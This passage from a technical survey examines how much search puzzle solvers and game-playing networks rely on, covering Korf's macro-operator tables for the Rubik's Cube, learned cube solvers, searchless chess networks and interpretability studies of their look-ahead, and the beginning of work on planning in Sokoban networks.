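Each of these policies works in only one domain, so a network trained to stack blocks can't plan deliveries. *GADAR* (2026) tests a more general policy, which receives a description of the domain along with the state and the goal, and doesn't search. The researchers trained it on seven domains and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each of the eight. On large problems from the unfamiliar domain, it succeeded 22.6% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% for choosing actions at random. Its best result was 68%, in Visitall.

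## Rubik's Cube: a short list of reusable move sequences

Turning the six faces of a Rubik's Cube moves 12 edge pieces and 8 corner pieces around fixed centres. The pieces have about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements. Each face can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, which gives 18 moves. A table that stored one next move for every arrangement would take up about 27 million terabytes. Yet many people can solve any cube from a memorised list of move sequences.

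*CubeBench* (2025) describes one such method, which has seven steps. The solver makes a cross on the bottom layer, adds the bottom corners and fills in the middle layer, then takes four more steps to finish the top. Each step has its own move sequences, which leave the solved parts unchanged.

### Korf's table of sequences

The General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked through a list of subgoals and never undid one it had achieved. In *Macro-Operators* (1985), Richard Korf pointed out that this method fails on the cube, because pieces already in place usually have to move again before the others can be put in place.

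Korf couldn't find a useful measure of progress either. For the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, he calculated how far each of the 3,674,160 states is from the solution and compared these distances with four obvious scores, such as the number of pieces in the right place. None of the scores helped, and the states that looked closest to solved were further away than average.

Korf's solution was the *macro-operator*, a fixed sequence of moves that a program treats as a single step. A macro-operator may disturb pieces already in place, but by the end it restores them and places one more. Korf arranged the sequences in a table with a column for each piece, in the order the program places them, and a row for each position the piece might be in. The program finds the next piece, carries out the sequence in the matching cell, and goes on to the next column, without ever trying alternatives.

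Korf's simplest example is the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and a gap in a 3 × 3 frame. In the solved state, the gap is in the centre and the tiles run clockwise from 1 in the top left corner. The program places the gap first. Suppose tile 1 is then in the middle of the top row, next to its corner. The table's entry is "right, down, left, up", where each word is the direction in which a tile slides into the gap:

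1. A tile slides right, which moves the gap to the middle of the left side.
2. A tile slides down, which moves the gap to the top left corner.
3. Tile 1 slides left into the corner.
4. A tile slides up, which returns the gap to the centre.

This works no matter which numbers are on the other tiles. Later sequences are often longer because more tiles are already in place and must end up there again. For example, if tile 2 is in the bottom left corner, the table gives ten slides, which push tile 1 out of its corner and return it just before tile 2 reaches its place.

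### Why the table stays small

The gap can be in nine positions, tile 1 in the remaining eight, tile 2 in seven, and so on down to three for tile 6. The last two tiles are then automatically correct. There are therefore 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 states, but the table has only 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 42 cells. Seven of these cells are for pieces already in place, so the table needs 35 sequences.

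The property that makes this possible is *serial decomposability*. A puzzle has it if there is an order for the pieces in which the effect of any move on a piece depends only on the positions of that piece and the ones before it. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the positions in that order, every move f has the form

f(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = (f₁(s₁), f₂(s₁, s₂), …, fₙ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)).

Later pieces can't affect earlier ones. So if a sequence places tile 3 correctly in one state, it also works in every other state where tile 3 is in the same position and the earlier pieces are in place. Korf proved that every serially decomposable puzzle therefore has such a table if all its states are solvable. A puzzle with n pieces that can each take k positions independently has k^n states but needs at most kn sequences.

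The pieces of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in any order, because where a move sends a piece depends only on that piece's own position and orientation. In the 8-puzzle, the gap has to be placed first because its position determines which tiles can slide.

The property also depends on how we describe the puzzle. If we describe the 8-puzzle by which tile is in each position, instead of which position each tile is in, no order works. There is probably no fast general test for the property, so a puzzle can have a short rule without anyone having a quick way to tell. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that deciding whether a puzzle has the property is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

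### The cube in 238 sequences

Korf's table for the full cube has 238 sequences. Counting the possible positions of each piece gives the same total, if the edges are placed before the corners. The first edge piece can be in 12 places, either way round, and needs a sequence for each of the 23 cases in which it isn't already correct. The next edge needs 21, and so on down to 3, for a total of 143. The corners, which can each be in three orientations, need 23, 20, 17, 14, 11, 8 and 2, which adds 95. No sequence is longer than 14 moves, so at five bits a move the list takes up at most about two kilobytes.

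The solutions average 86.38 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and the longest takes 134. Any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Korf also asked ten people who could solve the cube, and their solutions averaged 125 moves. Most champion speed-solvers use CFOP, a four-stage method designed for speed rather than for the fewest moves. It takes about 50 moves, according to *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025).

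As with stacking blocks, finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution. To find shortest solutions, Korf (1997) returned to search in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*. His program estimated how far a state was from the solution using tables of the exact number of moves needed to solve selected groups of pieces. He suggested that the program's running time multiplied by its memory equals the number of states, so doubling the memory would halve the time. For larger cubes, *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (2026) gives a method whose solutions can be somewhat over twice the minimum length.

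### How the program found its sequences

Korf's program built the table by searching outwards from the solved cube. It applied a sequence of moves and checked how many pieces, in the chosen order, were still in place. If the first five were, the sequence belonged in the column for the sixth. The row was the sixth piece's position after the same moves in reverse. A single search could fill cells throughout the table.

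To shorten its search, the program also looked for two different sequences that send the first five pieces to the same positions. Performing one and then undoing the other leaves those five pieces where they started, so the program could find a ten-move sequence by searching only five moves deep.

This search filled all but seven cells and required storing about 50,000 states. The program filled the remaining cells by combining sequences it already had. Most of these seven new sequences were 14 moves long, although sequences of 12 moves were known. The process took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the time. By contrast, Korf estimated that trying states one after another at a million twists a second would take an average of 700,000 years to solve one cube.

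This is amortised search, so a defender of the five-step argument can fairly credit the table's success to search. Korf also had to choose the subgoals and a suitable description of the puzzle.

A few sequences were enough because placing later pieces doesn't undo earlier ones. The earlier search doesn't explain why the table is small, because the search was short for the same reason. The program examined a tiny fraction of the cube's states, yet its table solves all of them. If each arrangement had needed its own answer, no feasible search could have filled the table.

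Even building the table didn't require exponential search. Korf notes that a method by the mathematician Charles Sims could fill the whole table by combining sequences, starting from single turns. Others had shown that, for puzzles whose moves rearrange n objects, the number of steps in a similar method grows no faster than n^6. One could still call this search, since the method computes where each combination sends the pieces. It also produces much worse solutions, with single sequences of up to 217 moves.

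The choice of order had little effect on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube. When Korf tried 25 random orders, the average solution length varied by less than 10%. On the 8-puzzle, however, a deliberately poor order raised the average from 39.78 moves to 58.06. Guvenir and Ernst (1990) later described a method that learns the solving strategy as well as the sequences, so a person has to supply less.

If the puzzle changes, the table can't replace the search that produced it. Suppose one face of the cube jams. Turning the other five can still solve every arrangement, but any stored sequence that turns the jammed face is useless, and the table provides no way to find another. A program that searches at run time could leave out that face's moves.

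So the cube is a counterexample to the claim that solving an unseen problem requires search at run time. It supports the weaker claim that people often find good rules by searching beforehand.

### Solvers that learn an estimate

Korf suspected that any useful measure of progress on the cube would be very complicated. Neural networks have since learned such measures. Most of these studies count a half turn as two moves, a convention explained in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), so their solution lengths aren't directly comparable with Korf's.

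*Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* introduced DeepCubeA in 2019. Its network estimates how many moves remain from any state, replacing a table that would need an entry for every state. DeepCubeA uses these estimates to guide a search, and it found a shortest solution for 60.3% of its test cubes.

In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) trained the networks in their CayleyPy project on randomly scrambled cubes, to predict how many moves had scrambled each one. CayleyPy then uses *beam search*: it generates every state one move away, keeps the W states with the fewest predicted moves, and repeats from those.

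With W at about 16.8 million, a single network found shortest solutions for 97.3% of DeepCubeA's test cubes. Reducing W to 262,144 lowered this to 75.4%. Taking the best answer from 26 networks at the larger width raised the share from 97.3% to 98.4%. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference, but a wider search continued to shorten the solutions.

*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) tests search on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube with and without a learned estimate of the distance to the solved state. With a limit of 1,000 states per search, the search solved 58% of cubes using an estimate designed not to exceed the true distance, but only 2% with no estimate.

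In the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), language models had one attempt to write a cube-solving program from scratch, including the search. Counting a half turn as one move, the best program averaged 19.72 moves and took about 70 seconds per cube. Another averaged 21.15 moves but took only 1.9 seconds. The report compares these averages with 20, the most moves any cube needs, but very few cubes need that many, so even an average of 19.72 is higher than necessary.

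### Solving the cube with little or no search

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a good enough network makes search unnecessary. The network represents cube states so that those a few moves apart are close together. In the paper's "no search" setting, the solver looks at the state each move would produce and chooses the one closest to the solved state. It solved all 1,000 test cubes within 6,000 moves, averaging 449 moves. With a best-first search, which can return to earlier states, solutions averaged about 57 moves, but the solver found one for only 63% of cubes within its limit of 6,000 states.

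Partway through a solution, the solver often had blocks of matching pieces in place, much as people do, though nobody had programmed or rewarded this. It still predicts the result of every available move and compares the results, which counts as a search over consequences one move ahead.

Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, provide a better test. Their network takes only the current state and gives each move a probability. A solver that always takes the most probable move can therefore choose it without generating the states that the moves would lead to. They also combined the network with beam search and compared it with CayleyPy, allowing 100 steps per cube. They report average solution lengths only where a solver solved every cube.

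| States kept at each step | Move network: solved | Move network: average length | CayleyPy: solved | CayleyPy: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | – | 0% | – |
| 8 | 98.4% | – | 0.1% | – |
| 64 | 100% | 25.33 | 68.7% | – |
| 512 | 100% | 23.49 | 100% | 24.34 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 22.42 | 100% | 22.44 |
| 262,144 | 100% | 21.20 | 100% | 21.15 |

The first row is the closest to a rule, although the network might predict outcomes internally. It solves nearly half the cubes from a tiny sample of their possible states. Ziarko and colleagues' solver solved every cube, but it had 6,000 moves instead of 100. A very small search corrected most of the network's failures, and widening it further mainly shortened the solutions. The 4 × 4 × 4 cube needed more search. The network solved 7% of these cubes when it kept eight states at each step, and all of them only when it kept 4,096.

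Morozov and colleagues also trained a network to sort 20 items by swapping neighbours. The network saw about a billion of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders in training. It sorted all 500 test cases in the fewest possible swaps when it always took the most probable swap. Random orders need about 95 swaps on average, but the training sequences were 50 swaps long. The very simple rule of swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order gives a shortest solution to this puzzle, but nobody knows a comparably simple rule for the cube.

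## Chess: strong play without a search tree

Nobody has found a short list of rules for choosing chess moves like the 238 sequences that solve any Rubik's Cube. Chess programs have nearly always chosen moves by searching through possible continuations. Some neural networks now play strongly without a search tree, and researchers have looked inside one of them for signs of look-ahead.

### Shannon's dictionary

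Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered two ways to play perfectly and rejected both. The first was to follow every line of play to the end of the game. One move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so there are about 10^120 lines. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, repeats Shannon's estimate that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

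The second way is a dictionary that gives the best move for every position. Shannon estimated the number of positions as

64! / (32! (8!)² (2!)⁶),

or roughly 10^43. The formula counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares when identical pieces are interchangeable. It leaves out positions in which pieces have been captured, and it includes impossible ones, such as those with a pawn on the first row.

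Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* gives a better estimate. He and his collaborators sampled two million random positions and, for each one, either found a game that leads to it or proved that no such game exists. A discussion thread, *On the number of chess positions*, puts the margin of error at about 0.6%. Nearly all of these positions contain promoted pieces, since Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements have none. Russell and Norvig's figure for chess, 10^150, is much larger because their table has an entry for every history, while a dictionary needs little more than the current position.

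Suppose the dictionary uses one byte for each position. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the density Shieber assumed for his realistic conversation table, it would take up nearly three times the volume of the Sun. If it left out positions with promoted pieces, it could still take up as much as 30% of the volume of the Earth.

Shannon proposed that a program instead look a few moves ahead, score each resulting position, and assume that each side chooses the moves that are best for it. The score would mostly count the pieces on each side. Such a score is misleading halfway through a series of captures, so he also suggested following forcing lines further than quiet ones.

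Shannon also mentioned Nim, a game in which an exact score is easy to calculate. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, which have a single one in the middle column. The player to move can win by taking two objects from the first heap, which leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every count is even. This rule works for heaps of any size and doesn't require following any line of play, but nobody knows a comparable formula for chess.

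### Endgame tables

Programmers have built Shannon's dictionary for positions with very few pieces. An *endgame tablebase* stores the result, under perfect play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, including the kings. These are approximate sizes for Syzygy, a widely used set that Ronald de Man designed. The position counts leave out mirror images and positions where castling is possible.

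| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 17 terabytes |

The seven-piece endgame files use about a third of a bit per position, so these positions have regularities that compression can exploit. But each extra piece still makes the files more than 100 times larger, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

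A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from every possible checkmate. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program applies these rules repeatedly until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. This search happens at design time and covers every position in the table.

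Syzygy stores results instead of moves. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best result. The files also record how far away the next capture or pawn move is, because a program that only chose moves that kept the win could move its pieces back and forth without ever winning.

### Learning from a search engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested whether a network could learn to approximate the results of a search. The researchers collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a chess website. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced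 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

The researchers divided the chance of winning into 128 equal ranges. They trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict the correct range from a position and a move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

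The largest network could not have stored all its training data. At seven bits each, the 15.3 billion answers take up about 13 gigabytes even without the positions, while the network's 270 million parameters take up about one gigabyte at 32 bits each. Ruoss and colleagues also found that 14.7% of test positions from ordinary games had appeared in training, mostly positions from the opening, but only 1.33% of the starting positions of their 10,000 test puzzles had. The largest network solved 95.4% of these puzzles, so memorised positions can account for very little of its success.

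The puzzles had difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867, and a solution counted only if every move was correct. The two smaller networks solved 88.9% and 94.5%, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Stockfish did best in every difficulty group. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, which combine neural networks with search, came next, followed by the largest of the new networks.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A 200-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. The largest network reached 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups rarely play each other, and that programs may be better at punishing tactical mistakes.

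The gap between the network and its teacher, Stockfish, is clearer in a tournament between programs. The network was again rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with the time limit used for the training data. With that difference in rating, the network would score about 9% of the points against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

They also tried the smallest network on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles each player's back row at the start. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The pieces move as usual, so these games mostly combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. New positions in ordinary chess resemble the network's training positions much more closely. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) is more favourable to searchless networks. It reports that one trained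 with Stockfish 17 as the teacher behaved compositionally on positions unlike those in its training data.

### Comparing outcomes one move ahead

Ruoss and colleagues call their program searchless because it builds no search tree. But it does compare predicted outcomes, because it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the highest. They also trained two other types of network, which choose moves differently:

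- One predicts the chance of winning from a position alone. The program makes each legal move on a copy of the board and chooses the resulting position that is worst for the opponent.
- The other copies Stockfish's choices. It takes in a position and gives each move a probability, and the program plays the most probable move.

Evaluating the position after each move is a one-move search, like the one in Ziarko and colleagues' cube solver. The copying network has the form of a rule. The main network falls between these two because it predicts how good the result of a move will be, but doesn't output the resulting position, the opponent's reply or anything later.

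A sharp division between rules and search therefore mixes up whether a system chooses moves by their predicted outcomes with how far it follows each line of play. Choosing by predicted outcomes matters even if the system looks only one move ahead. For example, a program could use the main network to lose on purpose by choosing the move with the lowest score. The copying network is less suitable for this because it learned only which move is best and ranks the other moves much less accurately.

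When Ruoss and colleagues trained small versions of all three networks on the same number of examples, both networks that predict winning chances were about 250 points stronger than the one that copies moves. The researchers think this is mainly because the copying network's training data contains no information about how good the other moves are. The difference therefore doesn't measure the benefit of comparing outcomes alone.

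AlphaZero and Leela are a closer comparison. Each has a *policy* output, which gives every move a probability, and a *value* output, which predicts the result of the game. Ruoss and colleagues tested both programs in three ways: playing the most probable move, playing the legal move with the best predicted result, and choosing a move after 400 steps of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising continuations more often than others.

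| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Most probable move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | One-move comparison | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 steps | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Most probable move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | One-move comparison | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Tree search, 400 steps | 2858 | 99.6% |

Comparing outcomes one move ahead adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Tree search adds at least another 440 to each. Without comparing outcomes at all, Leela is about as strong as the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

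Comparing moves one at a time can delay or prevent a win from a won position. In one game, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves or in five, but it placed both options in the highest range of winning chances and chose the slower one. Because it doesn't store a plan between moves, it may keep switching between winning plans and never complete one. Syzygy avoids this problem by storing distances. Ruoss and colleagues instead had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish gave all five a winning chance above 99%. The networks' Lichess ratings against people and other programs therefore include some help from Stockfish's search.

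When a program chooses a move by looking only one move ahead, its strength depends almost entirely on how good its predictions are. It would play perfectly with a tablebase, but if it only counted pieces, it would take any piece it could, even a defended one. A better evaluation can therefore replace some of the search tree. But a network might produce a good evaluation either by recognising patterns in the current position or by working out future moves internally.

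### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used it without any external search. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists at every layer, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square and leave the rest alone.

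In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White starts by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead to this checkmate, the numbers it computes for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching, the method that Nikankin and colleagues used for addition. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that made the correct first move bad. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's network but barely affected a much weaker one. Then they ran Leela's network on the original puzzle and replaced its numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed puzzle.

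In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the change, even the most influential had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a route by which this information travels. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which pass information between parts of the input, here between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads pass information between squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between,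 and seem to help work out what the piece could do after the third move.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe trained on the chess network predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. As with the periodic features in the addition models, finding this information doesn't show that the network uses it, so the patching and connection experiments are the more important evidence.

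All these results come from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500. They removed puzzles in which the weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or Leela's network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also kept only puzzles in which the weaker network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. The 92% therefore applies to hard puzzles that Leela's network solves and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict, so it does not measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

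In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The two squares match in only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the squares differed, and in those puzzles the connection in layer 12 mattered less than that head's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't claim that the network compares several lines.

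### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's destination affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This result is the closest to evidence that the network compares alternatives internally.

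Other results fit less well with search. The head in layer 12 responds to particular patterns of destination squares, wherever in the line they occur, and matters more when the line ends in checkmate. The opponent's moves had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles unless they landed on the same square as one of the player's moves. A search would normally depend on the opponent's best reply. Cruz's probes found some information about these replies, so the network may use it in a way that patching doesn't detect. He acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

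### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They converted the numbers at each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. At the input, the most probable moves depend on little more than the type of piece. Early layers favour captures, while later ones favour checks and then more complicated moves. In one tournament, the network was rated 993 when stopped after six of its 15 layers, 1670 after 14, and 2268 when run in full.

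Sometimes a middle layer gives the correct move the highest probability but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them. A layer could choose a correct move by luck, so they kept only puzzles where, once the earlier moves had been played, the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

Repeating the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles the network failed to solve showed similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. A probe could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. So the network had often represented the winning line even though it chose a different move.

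About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. To test this, they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

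The training objective doesn't explain these errors. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move, and on forgotten puzzles an average of 93.1% of those visits went to the correct move. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so looking one move ahead and comparing these two positions would have corrected nearly all the errors.

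Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on each move's probability, and simpler preferences can outweigh it. If the network chose moves by search, it should play a winning line once it has found one. In this respect it resembles the language models that add numbers using many overlapping heuristics. However, Sandmann and colleagues did their causal tests on only one network, and they don't have a precise account of how the preference for safe play works.

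### The strongest networks without a search tree

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Leela's developers now use. The design adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position on the board. Adding it to Leela raised the full engine's strength by more than 100 points and helped Leela win tournaments against Stockfish.

According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the network Leela's developers released is the strongest that plays without a search tree. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further by having it play against itself without search. It then solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of puzzles with a checkmate in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. When they trained it only on puzzles, it solved even more of them but lost about 260 rating points. So skill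 at puzzles, where all the evidence of look-ahead comes from, is a poor guide to playing strength.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling these networks grandmasters because the ratings come from fast online games or games between programs. The only other games they found against a person were in a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 network won all five against a player rated over 2100. No such network has been tested at the long time limits used in major tournaments.

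*CHSM8* (2026) re-rates the three networks from Ruoss and colleagues by playing them against Stockfish. The 136-million-parameter network rated highest at 2584, and the 270-million-parameter network rated 2505. Larger networks may therefore not keep getting stronger, although the original tournament ranked these two in the opposite order.

Search still makes play much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1658 when it plays its most probable move reaches 3251 with 100,000 search steps per move, though the last tenfold increase in steps added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, as of April 2026. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so they can't be compared directly with those of searchless networks.

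Better training can sometimes make up for a lack of search. *CHSM8* describes ChessLFM, a network that gains about 310 points when it searches but takes about 30 times as long per move. In direct games, two networks that choose moves in a single pass still beat it by about 50 to 70 points.

### Has pattern recognition replaced search?

These networks recognise patterns well enough to replace some of the search during play. A single pass through a network can beat most amateurs, usually in positions that nobody has played before. But tree search still makes the same networks much stronger. The networks also learned their patterns from searches, either from Stockfish's estimates or from the visits that Leela's tree search made, so much of the search took place at design time, as with Korf's table for the cube.

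On another reading, training compressed the results of search into the network, and some of the search reappears when it chooses a move. The first claim follows from how researchers trained these networks. The second has some support, because Leela's network represents later moves and uses them to choose the current one. But a network can learn the results of a search without learning its method. Nobody has shown that the network follows several lines, evaluates where each one ends, and chooses by comparing those evaluations. Cruz's experiment with two lines comes closest, but the weak effect of the opponent's replies and the forgotten puzzles count against a complete search.

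The evidence best fits a network that has learned to look ahead in certain kinds of tactical position and combines the results with simpler patterns. How much look-ahead contributes in ordinary positions is unknown. Cruz proposes testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules. Patterns tied to ordinary chess should become less reliable, while a general method of looking ahead should still work if the network can take the new rules into account.

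## Sokoban: plans formed inside a trained network

Researchers have traced how a network forms plans in Sokoban in more detail than anyone has for chess. In this puzzle, a player walks around a grid and solves a level by pushing a box onto every target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the square beyond it is empty, and the player can't pull boxes.

### Irreversible pushes

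A box pushed into a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A rule that checks the neighbouring squares can avoid this mistake, but other mistakes depend on squares much further away. For example, a box against the outer wall of a rectangular room can only slide along that wall. Pushing it there makes the level unsolvable unless there is a target along the wall that no other box needs.

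Mistakes are easier to fix in block stacking than in Sokoban, because a misplaced block can always go onto the table. Sokoban has no place where a box can always be set aside, and the player often has to move the boxes in a particular order.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* explains that Culberson constructed levels that imitate a computer with limited memory. His proof depends on positions from which the player can't recover. The paper also gives another proof that works even for levels without walls.

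If every solvable level had a solution of polynomial length, a fast program could check that solution, and Sokoban would be in NP. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is larger than NP, so some levels probably need far longer solutions, unlike any block-stacking problem. Judging whether a single push is safe is about as hard as judging a whole level, since a push is safe only if the resulting position can still be solved. A small, fast test for safe pushes on levels of every size would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

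These results are about how difficulty grows with level size, but researchers have mostly trained networks on small levels. The usual levels have four boxes and at most 64 open squares, so each has at most about 38 million positions. But there are about 6 × 10^29 ways to place four boxes, four targets and a player on separate squares and make every other square either wall or floor. Many of these layouts have no solution, but a table covering the rest would still be far too large to store. One of the trained networks has 1.29 million parameters, which take up about five megabytes at 32 bits each.

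### A network trained by reward alone

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it the puzzle's rules or a planning program. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training adjusted the network's parameters to make moves that led to higher rewards more likely.

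The network's memory holds a list of numbers for each square of the board. Three layers update this memory in turn, and each square's new numbers depend mainly on the old numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. In the main version, the three layers run three times before every move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without a memory solved 96%, and one whose memory wasn't arranged by square solved 74%. A design that simulates future moves with a learned model of the puzzle solved 84%.

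Guez and colleagues also tried a harder set of levels, each of which a weaker network had failed ten times. When they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the main type of network solved about 5% more of these levels. The extra steps gave it more computing time but no new information. The network whose memory wasn't arranged by square didn't improve with the extra steps.

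They defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. Their network meets this definition, but a rule can meet it too. Column addition, for example, works on numbers nobody has added before and takes more steps for longer numbers. Behaviour alone therefore couldn't show whether the network searched, and later researchers looked inside it.

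### Walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design for two billion steps. Standing still for six steps raised its success rate on the harder levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this delay, the network without it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

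Without a forced delay, the network often walks the player in a circle before touching a box, even though every step costs reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. Several experiments suggest that they give the network time to compute:

- Six steps of standing still at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with standing still for the same number of steps, the network afterwards made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
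- When they retrained the network with a cheaper option of standing still, it used this option in place of many of the circles.

Some of the circles may still be accidents. But the network apparently learned to delay when it needed more time, even though training rewarded it only for solving levels quickly.

### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for plans in another network of this design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen.

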